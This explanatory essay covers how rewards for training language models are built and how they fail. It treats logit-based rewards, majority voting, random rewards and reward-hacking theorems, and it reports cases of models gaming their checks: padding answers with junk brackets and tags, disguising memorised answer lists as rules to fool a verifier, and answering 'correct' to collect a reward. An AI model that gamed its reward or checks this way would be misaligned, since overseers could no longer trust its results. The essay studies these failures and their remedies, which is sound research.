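where Q(s,a) is the logit. The letter Q comes from reinforcement learning, where a Q-value is the total reward to expect from taking an action now and acting well afterwards. Li and colleagues treat the logits as Q-values, and they justify this with inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward from an expert's behaviour. The version they use assumes that the expert chooses actions with exactly the probabilities in this formula, so that better actions are more likely but not certain. Finding the Q-values that best explain the expert's choices is then the same calculation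 as training a language model to predict the expert's text. A trained model's logits therefore solve both problems.

To get from Q-values to rewards, let V(s) be the logarithm of the sum in the formula. It stands for the value of having reached the text s. The soft Bellman equation says that an action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the value of the text s′ that results from it. Solving for the reward gives

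r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − V(s′) = log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

The second form follows because log π(a | s) is Q(s,a) − V(s). (The paper also has a temperature, which is 1 in these formulas.)

Suppose a reply to the daughter whose father hit his head has two words, with two options for each. The logits for the first word are 2 for "Go" and 1 for "Wait", so V at the start is log(e² + e¹), or about 2.31. After "Go", the logits are 3 for "now" and 0 for "later", so V is log(e³ + e⁰), or about 3.05. Let V after the last word be zero.

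| Reply | Reward for first word | Reward for second word | Total | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Go now" | 2 − 3.05 = −1.05 | 3 − 0 = 3.00 | 1.95 | −0.36 |
| "Go later" | 2 − 3.05 = −1.05 | 0 − 0 = 0.00 | −1.05 | −3.36 |

Both totals are 2.31 higher than the log-probability, which is V at the start. The same thing happens with answers of any length, because every V in the middle is added once and subtracted once. What remains is

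total reward = log π(answer | prompt) + V(start) − V(end).

V(start) depends only on the prompt. If V(end) is fixed, answers to the same prompt are ranked by their log-probability and nothing else.

### What the total measures

Li and colleagues treat the last token slightly differently, setting Q rather than V to zero after the end of the answer. By their definition, V(end) is then the logarithm of the vocabulary size, about 11.9 for 150,000 tokens. Their formula for the total omits this term, which doesn't change the ranking because the term is the same for every answer. But the end condition is a convention that the model never learned. Adding 5 to every logit at one position raises V there by 5 and leaves all the probabilities unchanged, so the training objective doesn't determine V. The reward for an individual token is therefore partly arbitrary, unlike the log-probability of the whole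 answer.

So the endogenous reward measures how expected an answer is, given the prompt and what the model learned in training. Li and colleagues similarly note that a response seen often in the training data gets a higher reward. If most people online tell worried relatives to relax after a bump on the head, a soothing reply to the daughter may score higher than an urgent one. *LC-ERD* (2026), which builds on the same identity, claims that the reward captures the logical consistency of the training data, but the algebra doesn't show this, because a popular misconception can also have a high probability.

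The plain total of the log-probabilities also penalises length. A 300-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.8 scores about −67, lower than the roughly −51 for a 100-token answer with a typical token probability of 0.6.

In their tests, Li and colleagues replaced the plain total with a weighted one, giving each token less weight than the one before it, reasoning that early tokens influence later ones. In most tests the weight fell by 5% per token, which puts half the weight of a long answer on the first 14 tokens and 95% on the first 60. A reply to the daughter would be judged mostly on its first few sentences. With unequal weights, the V terms no longer cancel, so the tested score depends on the arbitrary part of the logits and the theory doesn't quite apply to it.

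### What the theorems assume

The paper's main theorem concerns a policy trained by reinforcement learning on the endogenous reward. Let H be the length of the answer and ε the largest gap between the expert's and the model's log-probability for any token in any context. Measured by the true reward, the original model falls short of the expert by at most a constant multiple of H²ε, and the trained policy by at most a constant multiple of Hε. Doubling the length quadruples the first limit but only doubles the second, because a model that only imitates can make an odd choice early on, end up in text unlike anything the expert wrote, and make further errors there. Both results are upper limits, so the trained policy's smaller limit doesn't prove that it is better than the original model. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy for the reward.

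Pan and colleagues list two further assumptions in their survey. One is that adding a given token to a text always produces the same new text, which is harmless. The other is that the training text consists of near-optimal demonstrations by an expert, which is hard to believe of text from the web. The theorem also assumes that the true reward is the one implied by the expert's probabilities, which makes the expert's most likely answer the best by definition. A reader who doubts that common answers are good answers has no reason to accept this.

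Another theorem shows that the preference probabilities predicted by the endogenous reward differ from the true ones by at most Hε/2, where H is the answer's length in tokens and ε limits how far the model's token probabilities can be from the expert's. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so for a 500-token answer the bound is informative only if ε is below 0.004. This requires the model's probability for every token to be within about 0.4% of the expert's.

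If such training maximises the log-probability under the original model minus β times the KL divergence from that model, the best policy raises each original probability to the power 1 + 1/β and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 1, two answers with probabilities of 60% and 40% move to 69% and 31%. With β = 0.01, the value in the paper's experiment, the first answer's probability would rise to almost 100%. GRPO's normalisation and the unequal token weights make the real change less extreme, but the model still gives its most probable answer more often than before.

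Li and colleagues argue that extracting a new reward from the trained policy and training again would bring no further gains, because the policy is already the best one for its own reward. They also warn that the method could amplify biases, since the model could reward itself for answers that fit its learned patterns but are false or harmful. They suggest occasionally correcting it with human feedback or fixed rules, which would bring back some of the labels that the method was meant to avoid.

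### How well it picks the better answer

Li and colleagues tested the reward on the answer pairs of RM-Bench, using probabilities from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small general model. For the last row of the table, the same model served as an ordinary judge, prompted to answer yes or no to whether a response is good.

| Reward (accuracy in %) | Chat | Mathematics | Code | Safety | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
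| Endogenous reward | 84.7 | 56.7 | 53.2 | 91.2 | 70.2 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8 billion parameters | 69.5 | 60.6 | 54.5 | 95.7 | 70.1 |
| Nemotron-340B-Reward | 71.2 | 59.8 | 59.4 | 87.5 | 69.5 |
| Probability of "yes" | 60.1 | 58.5 | 36.8 | 86.4 | 64.6 |

It is impressive that a method without any training matches models trained on large sets of preferences. But its lead of 0.1 points is too small to mean anything, and the averages may not be comparable, because the endogenous reward's four scores average about 71.5, not the reported 70.2, while the two trained models' scores do match their published averages. The endogenous reward is strongest in chat. In mathematics and code, where answers can be checked, it scores not far above the 50% that guessing would give.

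Li and colleagues say the yes-or-no judge is a special case of the theory, because its score is also the log-probability of a token. The theory therefore covers both the first and last rows, and gives no reason to expect either to do better.

The prompt can change which answers receive high rewards, which matters for a generalist reward model. On a dataset with separate preferences for four professional fields, the reward picked the preferred academic answer 76.9% of the time when the prompt described the academic field, but 30.4% of the time when it described entertainment. On a broader collection of individual preferences, its accuracy averaged 59.3%, compared with 56.9% for the best judge built from the same model.

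The only training experiment used Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics, and a frozen copy of the same model supplied the reward. The trained model's average over five mathematics benchmarks rose from 33.0% to 38.8%, and its score on MATH-500 rose from 63.0% to 67.4%. Li and colleagues call these results initial. They compare the trained model only with the original model, not with a model trained on a different reward.

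### Votes, certainty and reference answers

Three other methods also take a reward from the model's own output distribution. *TTRL* (2025), short for test-time reinforcement learning, turns the majority vote among a model's own answers into a reward:

r = 1 if the final answer matches the most common one, and 0 otherwise.

This can work even when most answers are wrong, as long as the errors are scattered. If 40% of the answers are correct and the rest are spread evenly over six different mistakes, the correct answer wins the vote. *TTRL* reports that a model can end up more accurate than the majority vote it started from.

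*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) introduces Intuitor, which rewards certainty. At each position, it measures how far the model's probabilities are from a uniform distribution U that gives every token the same chance. The reward for an answer is the average over its positions:

r = average of KL(U ‖ π(· | text so far)).

With a vocabulary of four tokens, probabilities of 25% each score 0. Probabilities of 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% score 0.43, and 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% score 2.08. The score at a position doesn't depend on which token the model chose, so it carries even less information about the content than the log-probability does.

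The two rewards give similar results. *Co-rewarding* (2025) lists 28 pairs of benchmark scores for models trained with one or the other. Certainty scores higher in 15 pairs and majority voting in 12, with one tie, and the difference is always less than five points.

*RLPR* (2025) rewards the model for giving a high probability to a reference answer. In its simplest form,

r = π(reference answer | prompt, the model's reasoning).

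If the model's reasoning about a physics problem raises the probability of the correct formula from 10% to 60%, the reward rises too, and nobody has to write a program that recognises every way of stating the formula. The reference answer adds information from outside the model, which neither a vote nor a certainty score does. But needing a reference answer means the method can't be used for tasks that don't have one, such as the biologist's plan.

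### When training goes on too long

Majority voting rewards a model for its most common answer, even when that answer is wrong. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, studied this in long training runs of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The model wrote 32 solutions to each problem and earned a reward for those whose answers matched the majority. They measured accuracy on three sets of competition problems not used in training.

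On two of three training sets, voting did about as well as training with the correct answers, and at its peak it roughly doubled the original model's accuracy on all three. On the third and hardest set, about 17,000 competition problems, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps at 75% of the final accuracy from training with correct answers. It then collapsed, while the reward and the KL divergence from the original model jumped. The model had learned to write essentially random text followed by the same answer to almost every problem, so all 32 solutions agreed and each earned the full reward.

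There is a mathematical reason to expect this. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves that majority-vote training drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to 1, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model gives one particular wrong answer 40% of the time and the right answer 30% of the time. The wrong answer usually wins the vote, training makes it more common, and the next vote favours it more strongly. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the same cycle and breaks it by checking answers with outside tools.

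Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to prevent or delay the collapse:

- They stopped training at the peak, which they could find with correct answers to only 1% of the problems.
- They took the majority answers from the original model once and kept them fixed. Training stayed stable and reached about the same accuracy as with votes updated at every step.
- They trained only on the easiest third of the problems, and it was enough to choose those on which the votes agreed most.

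The first of these needs some correct answers. The second suggests that Li and colleagues were wise to freeze the model that supplies their reward.

Very small sets of problems also seem safe. When the model trained on the 30 problems of one competition, its answers to each problem soon became identical and so received identical rewards. Identical rewards leave the policy unchanged, so training stopped before the model could learn the stock answer.

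Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, tested certainty and two related rewards. One of the related rewards is the log-probability of the answer divided by its length, so their experiment with it is the closest available test of the endogenous reward in longer training. The important difference is that they used the current policy's probabilities instead of a frozen copy's. They prove, under simplifying assumptions, that all three rewards make the policy's output less varied.

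Zhang and colleagues trained three small Qwen models on 7,500 mathematics problems. Accuracy generally rose for about 20 steps and then fell, eventually below its starting level. Most of the early gain came from following the required answer format, and only a little came from better reasoning. Words like "but" and "wait", which often mark the point where a model reconsiders, became rarer during training. Models that had already learned to follow instructions gained little or got worse. The researchers' explanation is that these models were already certain before this training, which left this kind of reward little to add.

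One model family, Qwen2.5-Math, was an exception and kept improving throughout. Li and colleagues used this family for their only training experiment, so their gain may not carry over to other models.

Several 2026 papers try to improve majority voting. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a vote discards all information about the losing answers, some of which may be correct. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards an answer only when agreement is strong, and otherwise mainly marks unlikely answers as wrong. There is still no accepted account of when a vote is good enough. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) says it is unsettled when training without labels works, and *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds no formal framework for when majority-vote labels are reliable.

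### Gains from random rewards

Some models improve even when the reward contains no information, which is an even more awkward result for all these methods. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on mathematics problems and changed only the reward. The model scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training.

| Reward of 1 for | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|
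| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The original model's majority answer | 27.1 |
| An answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Half of all responses, chosen at random | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The random reward took the model to 70.8%, higher than the 67.4% that Li and colleagues reached with the endogenous reward on the same benchmark and base model. The training data and prompts differed, so this doesn't prove that random rewards are better. But because a random reward can do this well, the gain of 4.4 points is no evidence that the endogenous reward recognises good solutions. To show that it does, the endogenous reward would have to beat a random one in the same set-up, preferably with several kinds of model.

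In the 2026 version of their paper, Shao and colleagues say a model can learn from random rewards because of clipping, a part of GRPO that stops an update from changing a token's probability by more than a set proportion. With a limit of 20%, a token at 90% stops falling at 72%, but clipping doesn't restrict its rise because the upper limit would be 108%, which no probability can reach. Random pushes up and down would normally cancel out, but with clipping they tend to favour whatever the model already did most.

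One such habit happens to be useful in Qwen2.5-Math, which often reasons by writing Python code, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time with code and 28.0% without. Training with spurious rewards raised the share of answers with code from 65% to over 90%. Li and colleagues' example of their own training's success shows the opposite change. The same model drifted into Python before training and wrote a short solution without code afterwards, so the gains from the two kinds of training may have different causes.

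Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test problems. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to data contamination, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to memorised shortcuts inside the model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) agrees that clipped training on random rewards mainly changes how varied the output is, but describes its own training data as uncontaminated. Shao and colleagues' results on AIME 2025, a competition held after the models' training data ended, fit the suspicion. Rewarding correct answers had a clear advantage there, and the other rewards changed accuracy by between −0.4 and +4.5 points.

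The starting score is also questionable. Li and colleagues measured the same base model at 63.0% on MATH-500, 13.6 points higher than Shao and colleagues did. Shao and colleagues note that the model is very sensitive to the wording of the prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compare the baselines in reinforcement learning papers with official or standardised scores, and *Spurious Rewards* is the first paper on their list. They argue that training should at least beat a good prompt given to the untrained model.

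Neither objection makes the gains from methods that use a model's own probabilities more credible, since a low baseline or a leaked test would inflate those gains as well. Shao and colleagues also retested *TTRL* on ten models. It worked on the Qwen models but often brought no gain on Llama and OLMo, two other families of open models.

### What reaches beyond mathematics

The failures extend to other subjects more clearly than the gains do. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) trained a small Qwen model on science questions with majority voting. By step 846, the model gave 0 as its final answer to every question. When asked how much sugar to dissolve in 100 grams of water, it worked out the correct 68.4 grams and then answered 0. All its other attempts at the question also ended in 0, so the answer matched the majority and received the full reward.

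On open-ended tasks, there is usually nothing to vote on. Grouping replies to the daughter by their main advice would allow a vote, but the vote would leave out everything else in the replies.

One could instead reward a judge for consistency, for instance when it gives the same verdict twice. But this allows the same degenerate solution, since a judge that gives every answer 7 out of 10 is perfectly consistent. *Co-rewarding* makes this kind of cheating harder for policies by comparing answers to a question with answers to a rephrased version of it. In its mathematics experiments, accuracy stayed stable, while plain majority voting collapsed on all three models. Rephrasing can expose answers that depend on the wording, but not errors that the model repeats under every wording.

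Certainty and log-probability can score any text, so they are the only rewards in this group that a developer could apply to advice or research plans without a reference answer. For the endogenous reward, the only evidence on such tasks comes from the preference benchmarks, where it did well on chat. None of the training runs used open-ended prompts, so we don't know what a policy would learn from the reward on them. The biologist would have particular reason to worry, because the reward would give a plan a lower score for an unusual idea even if that idea explained why the cells are dying.

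## What theorems say about a perfect proxy

Each reward discussed so far failed somewhere, but one could blame the particular method each time. A few mathematical results address the general case. They show that even a proxy that ranks every answer correctly may not match true quality closely enough for a developer to optimise it safely without limit.

### Why a correct ranking is not enough

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of the problem. They take a true reward and a proxy, and write J(π) for the average reward of a policy π. The two rewards are hackable if there are policies π and π′ with

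J_true(π) > J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′).

Moving from π to π′ then raises the proxy score and lowers the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are unhackable.

The definition compares policies, and a policy is a set of probabilities over answers. A proxy can therefore fail the test even if it ranks every answer correctly. Suppose the daughter whose father hit his head could receive one of three replies:

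| Reply | True value | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the danger of blood thinners and sends him to hospital | 1 | 1 |
| Says only that he should get checked today | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Says he can wait at home | 0 | 0 |

A cautious policy that always gives the middle reply averages 0.9 in true value and 0.5 on the proxy. A bolder policy that tries to work out the danger gives the best reply 60% of the time, but misjudges the case and gives the worst reply the other 40%, so it averages 0.6 on both scales. The proxy scores the bolder policy higher, even though that policy is much worse for the father. The same proxy would score 100% on a benchmark of answer pairs.

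To be safe, the proxy has to match the true reward in the distances between replies as well as their order. Let the middle reply have true value v and proxy score w. A policy that gives the best reply with probability q and the worst with probability 1 − q scores q on both scales. If v and w differ, any q between them makes this policy better than the middle reply on one scale and worse on the other, so the rewards are unhackable only if w = v.

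Skalse and colleagues prove this for any environment with finitely many states and actions. Their theorem applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, which roughly means it includes some policy and every small adjustment of that policy's probabilities. On such a set, two unhackable rewards must rank all the policies in the same order, unless one of the rewards gives every policy the same score. For a single prompt, ranking them in the same order means that the proxy equals the true value times a positive constant, plus another constant.

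Exceptions always exist if the list of policies is finite. In one example, a robot chooses which rooms to clean, and cleaning the attic, bedroom and kitchen is worth 1 each. A proxy that rewards only the attic and bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen. Omissions are safe here as long as everything left out matters no more, combined, than any single thing that remains. Hardly any rubric for medical advice would meet that condition. The exception also doesn't cover training, because a language model's probabilities can change by arbitrarily small amounts, so its possible policies don't form a finite list.

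Skalse and colleagues infer that a reward for a narrow task can't safely stand in for broad human values. A reward function risks being hacked unless it encodes those values in full, which they think may be intractably hard. Their argument gives developers a reason to want a generalist reward model, but also not to expect a perfect one.

### When raters disagree

The theorem takes for granted that a true reward exists. With several raters there may not be one, even if each of them is perfectly consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of physicians rank three replies:

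- The first group prefers A to B and B to C.
- The second prefers B to C and C to A.
- The third prefers C to A and A to B.

Two thirds of the physicians prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No single score can agree with all three majorities, however many labels the developer collects.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what a standard reward model learns when raters differ in ways the data don't record. Hidden context is their term for anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the model's input, such as the rater's income or mood, or whether the instructions asked for helpfulness or harmlessness. They assume unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can assign any score to any answer. Bradley-Terry training then ranks answers by their Borda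 count, which is the average probability that an answer beats the alternatives. In the physicians' case, each reply beats one rival two thirds of the time and the other one third of the time, so all three tie. A real reward model would give them slightly different scores by accident, and GRPO's normalisation would then magnify the differences.

The Borda count does not reflect how much an answer matters to each rater. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot for college applicants whose users mostly come from well-off families. Suppose, with invented numbers, that information about a grant for poor students makes an answer 0.1 points less useful to 80% of users and 1 point more useful to the other 20%. The information adds 0.12 points on average, but the reward model still ranks it below other content because 80% of the comparisons go against it.

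The ranking also depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose 60% of raters prefer A to B and B to C, while 40% prefer B to C and C to A. With only A and B in the data, A wins by 60% to 40%. With C included, B ranks first, because it beats its rivals 70% of the time on average and A beats its rivals 60% of the time. Adding C reverses the order of A and B even though every rater prefers B to C and none has changed their mind about A and B.

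Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that raters can have an incentive to misreport their preferences to steer the result. Their method makes the disagreement visible, though it doesn't remove it, by having the reward model predict a distribution of scores for each answer. On data that mixed ratings for helpfulness with ratings for harmlessness, the model detected the conflict. When they penalized answers with a wide spread of scores, it less often preferred harmful answers that users had tricked a chatbot into giving. A wide spread on the reply to the daughter would show that physicians disagree about it. But training needs one number per reply, so someone still has to decide how disagreement should affect that number.

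### Small average errors and large losses

A trained policy can be bad even when a true reward exists and the reward model matches it closely on average. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2024) compares a reward model's average error on a data distribution with regret, which is how much true reward the resulting policy loses relative to the best possible one.

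If the data give every possible answer some probability, a low enough error guarantees low regret. But for any fixed error, however small, there are realistic data distributions under which a reward model with that error can still produce a policy with high regret.

Both results can hold because some answers are rare in the data. For a single prompt, let ε be the average error and d the probability of the rarest answer in the data. A policy that always gives the answer the reward model scores highest loses at most ε/d. If the rarest answer has a probability of one in a million, the error must be below one in ten million to guarantee a loss under 0.1. The rarest 300-token replies are so improbable that no achievable error would give a useful guarantee.

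Suppose one reply in 10,000 tells the daughter, in unusually convincing terms, that her father can wait. That reply is worth 0, but the reward model gives it 1. Every other reply is worth 0.5, and the model scores them correctly. The model's average error is 0.0001, which would look excellent on any test, but the policy that maximises the model's score always gives the dangerous reply.

A KL penalty helps only if it is strong. The best policy under the penalty multiplies each reply's starting probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.1, the dangerous reply's share grows from 0.01% to about 1.5%. With a weaker penalty, β = 0.04, it grows to 96%. Fluri and colleagues also find that high regret can occur despite this kind of regularisation. The stronger penalty also holds back good replies that are rare, because it depends only on probabilities and scores.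 An equally rare reply that really deserved a score of 1 would be held to 1.5% too, and the biologist's best plan may well be a rare one.

### How far training goes

These results describe what could happen, but a training run visits only a tiny fraction of possible policies. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that a hackable reward is far from certain to be hacked. A robot that learned to solve climate change would score poorly on a reward for washing dishes and very well on the true reward, so the two rewards are hackable. But nobody expects a robot to discover such a policy while learning to wash dishes.

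The theorem still applies when a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, because it also covers the policies sufficiently close to a given base policy, as a later summary of the paper, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, points out. However small the neighbourhood, it contains two policies that an imperfect proxy ranks in the wrong order. But the difference between them may be tiny, and training won't necessarily move from the better one to the worse one.

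In the example with three replies, whether the proxy does harm depends on what the policy can adjust. Suppose training can change the probability of each reply independently. As the KL penalty weakens, the average true value of the best penalised policy changes in proportion to the covariance between true value and proxy score. This covariance can't be negative when both rank the replies in the same order, so the policy only improves, and in the end it always gives the best reply. The proxy does harm when the policy can't change the replies' probabilities independently, for instance because one bold style of answering produces both the best reply and the worst. All of a language model's answers come from the same weights, so such links are probably common.

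*Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the 2022 definition too restrictive and proposes a weaker one, which *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) states formally. This definition covers only proxies that are reasonable targets, meaning that they correlate with the true reward on the answers of a reference policy. Such a proxy is hackable if the policy that maximises it has a lower true reward than the reference policy. The 2025 paper proves that its repaired rewards are not hackable in this sense.

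The weaker definition still applies to the two-style example. Suppose a reference policy uses the cautious style 90% of the time and the bold style 10%, for an average true value of 0.87. On its replies, the correlation between the proxy and the true value is 0.75, which many developers would be glad to have. If the policy can only choose how often to use each style, it maximizes the proxy by always using the bold style, which lowers its average true value to 0.6.

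*Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2026) tests how well different restraints work in practice. In one experiment, the team trained small Qwen models on grade-school mathematics, using a 1.5-billion-parameter judge that saw the correct answer and scored each solution from 1 to 5. Without any regularisation, the judge's score for the smaller policy climbed steeply, while accuracy on the test set peaked early. The policy had learned to inflate its score with superfluous brackets and invented HTML tags.

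The alternative to a KL penalty in these experiments is gradient regularisation, which adds a training penalty that grows with how sharply the proxy score changes when the policy's weights change slightly. The reasoning is that a false peak in the score is often narrow. For example, a judge may give full marks to a wrong answer with one particular arrangement of brackets and low marks to almost the same answer without it. Gradient regularisation pushes the policy towards broad peaks, where small changes make little difference to the score, without tying it to its starting point.

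| Regularisation | Judge, 0.5B policy | Judge, 1.5B policy | Answer key, 0.5B policy | Answer key, 1.5B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 20.7 | 1.9 | 52.1 | 72.9 |
| KL penalty | 24.2 | 55.5 | 44.2 | 72.4 |
| Gradient regularisation | 41.0 | 67.8 | 56.2 | 75.7 |

The table gives percentage accuracy on the test set after training. The larger policy lost nearly all its ability when it trained against the judge without either remedy. Both remedies prevented this, and stopping early would presumably have prevented some of the loss. Training against the answer key, even without regularisation, gave better results than training against the judge with either remedy. The larger policy had only one run per setting.

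Ackermann and colleagues derive their method from assumptions that language models don't strictly meet, including that answers vary continuously and that similar answers have similar true quality. They also warn that gradient regularisation could favour a peak that is broad but wrong. They saw no such case, but their clearest example of hacking involved odd formatting, which is a narrow exploit. A judge's bias towards long or soothing replies is probably broad, because a reply can be long or soothing in many ways, so gradient regularisation might do little against it.

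A policy also has to trigger a flaw during training before it can learn to exploit it. In the experiments with empty answers to mathematics problems, Lyu and colleagues found that in the main runs, no pattern caught on within 300 steps unless it initially earned at least about two rewards per step. The patterns that did catch on had collected between 234 and 804 rewards by then. A flaw that the starting policy almost never triggers may therefore stay harmless for a whole training run, though a longer run or a different starting policy could still reach it.

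### Random errors and systematic ones

The pattern of a judge's errors often matters more than their number, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. Most of those studies concern tasks with correct answers.

Suppose a checker accepts wrong answers at random with probability f and rejects correct ones at random with probability m. The average reward is then

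f + (1 − f − m) × c,

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. GRPO subtracts the group's average, which removes the first f. What remains is the true signal multiplied by J = 1 − f − m. With f = 10% and m = 20%, correct answers earn 0.8 on average and wrong ones 0.1, so the difference between them shrinks from 1 to 0.7. The policy learns more slowly but in the same direction. On average, such a checker gives the true reward times a positive constant plus another constant, which is the one kind of useful proxy that Skalse and colleagues' theorem allows.

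A policy can learn well despite a surprising amount of this noise. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which Lv and colleagues reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, so J was 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on a mathematics benchmark, compared with 75.9% without the noise. But a Llama model collapsed when they reversed 30%, even though J was 0.4, for which the formula predicts only slower learning. With a fixed training budget and a KL penalty, random errors can also lower the final accuracy.

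Developers who know the error rates can correct for them. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) derives a correction that makes the reward right on average. In the example above, it subtracts 0.1 from each reward and divides by 0.7, so a pass counts as 1.29 and a failure as −0.14. Correct answers then average 1 and wrong ones 0. The correction assumes that the errors depend only on whether the answer is correct. Gupta and Joshi report that a variant of it failed on wrong reference answers taken from the model's own mistakes, even with the true error rates supplied. They also report that nobody has tested these corrections against errors that a policy can exploit.

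A systematic error depends on a feature of the answer, such as a word or a format, and the policy can learn to produce that feature more often. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted such errors in a checker for sums with several decimal numbers. Random errors only delayed learning. A checker that rejected correct answers in a common mathematical format also only delayed learning, because the policy switched to another format.

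Wrongly accepting answers did more damage. According to Gupta and Joshi's survey, accuracy levelled off at 64.3% when the checker accepted any answer containing the word "Certainly", compared with 85.6% under a correct checker. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the word was "python". The policy trained with "Certainly" still did mostly sound arithmetic after writing the word, while the one trained with "python" wrote a short program, which it couldn't run, and made up the output instead of doing the calculation the task required.

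The checker's initial error rate didn't predict these outcomes, since a policy could collapse even if the checker accepted very few wrong answers at the start. Egashira and colleagues also compared checkers that accepted near misses on both sides of the correct answer with checkers that accepted them on only one side. The two-sided checker made more errors but caused a plateau, while the one-sided checker could cause a collapse, probably because a policy trained with it does best by aiming away from the correct answer. A developer who fixed the two-sided checker's errors on only one side could therefore make training worse.

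Judges of open-ended answers make both random and systematic errors. If a judge sometimes misread a reply to the daughter at random, it would mainly slow the policy's learning. But a judge that mistakes a calm tone for good advice would teach the policy to sound calm, and it could agree with physicians just as often as the first judge.

### Exact checkers are proxies too

A program that never makes a mistake can still check the wrong thing. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains, some heading east and some west, and asked for a general rule, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car". The checker tested whether the model's rule gave the right direction for every listed train.

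Some models simply listed the answers: train 0 goes east, train 1 goes east and so on. The checker accepts such a list because every direction in it is correct. GPT-5 sometimes made the list look like a rule by saying that a train goes east if it contains one of certain named cars. To catch both tricks, Helff and colleagues renamed the trains and cars and applied the model's original output again. Renaming breaks an answer that relies on specific names, but not a real rule, such as one about red cars.

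Only the models trained with verifiable rewards, from the GPT-5 and Olmo 3 families, used these shortcuts. GPT-5-mini took none at its lowest reasoning setting, 32 at the medium one and 84 at the highest, mostly on the harder problems. To test the cause, the team trained the same base model twice. With the original checker, a gap opened between the rewards the model earned and those it would have earned after the renaming. The gap stayed near zero when the checker included the renaming. This repair was possible because names don't affect a logical rule, but nobody has a comparable list of the details that shouldn't affect medical advice.

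Some checkers can confirm only one of two possible verdicts. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) studies a model that has to say whether a program is correct. If it answers "buggy", it must supply an input on which the program fails, and a test can confirm this. No set of tests can prove the answer "correct", so the model always gets a reward b for giving it. A confirmed bug earns a reward r, and the model's attempt to demonstrate a bug succeeds with probability p. On a faulty program, the false answer "correct" earns b for certain, while an honest attempt earns p × r on average. One of the paper's models succeeded 73.5% of the time before training with this reward, so if b and r were equal, it would have earned more on faulty programs by answering "correct".

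In the experiments, no run ended in habitual bluffing if p × r was greater than b at the start. Too large a reward for bugs caused the opposite problem. At three times the break-even point, two models called about half of the correct programs buggy. Another experiment used a logic task just below the break-even point to compare the real checker with a lottery that gave rewards at random, at the model's initial success rate. All four runs with the checker recovered from an early fall in honesty, because the models got better at the honest task and received more reward for it. All four lottery runs collapsed.

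A judge of advice creates a similar imbalance if it rewards advice whenever it finds no fault, because it then rewards advice whose faults are hard to find.

### What the theorems leave possible

No imperfect proxy is safe against every possible change of policy, and no single score can match every majority preference when people disagree. A low average error on a test set guarantees little about a policy that has moved away from the test data. These limits apply to any reward model, whatever its size and whether or not it writes critiques.

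The theorems don't rule out a reward model that greatly improves a policy within a limited range. The policies in the earlier experiments on overoptimisation improved before they got worse. But the theorems give no general way to calculate where the safe range ends for a particular judge and policy, so developers have to measure it.

Quantilizers, which Skalse and colleagues list among the alternatives to maximising a reward, can give a firmer guarantee than a KL penalty. A quantilizer takes the starting policy's answers, keeps a top fraction by proxy score, such as the best 10%, and picks one of these at random. With a 10% cutoff, no answer can become more than ten times as probable as before. The dangerous reply that had a chance of one in 10,000 now has at most one in 1,000, however wrong its proxy score is. The guarantee is weak if the starting policy often gives dangerous replies, and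 the same limit applies to rare excellent answers.

Developers can also test the trained policy and rely less on the reward. Skalse and colleagues recommend using learned rewards to train a policy in a controlled setting, then validating that policy before release. A policy can turn out well even if its reward was hackable, and developers need to check only the policy that training produced. For the daughter's question, physicians would read a sample of the finished model's replies, and would have to do so again after the next round of training.
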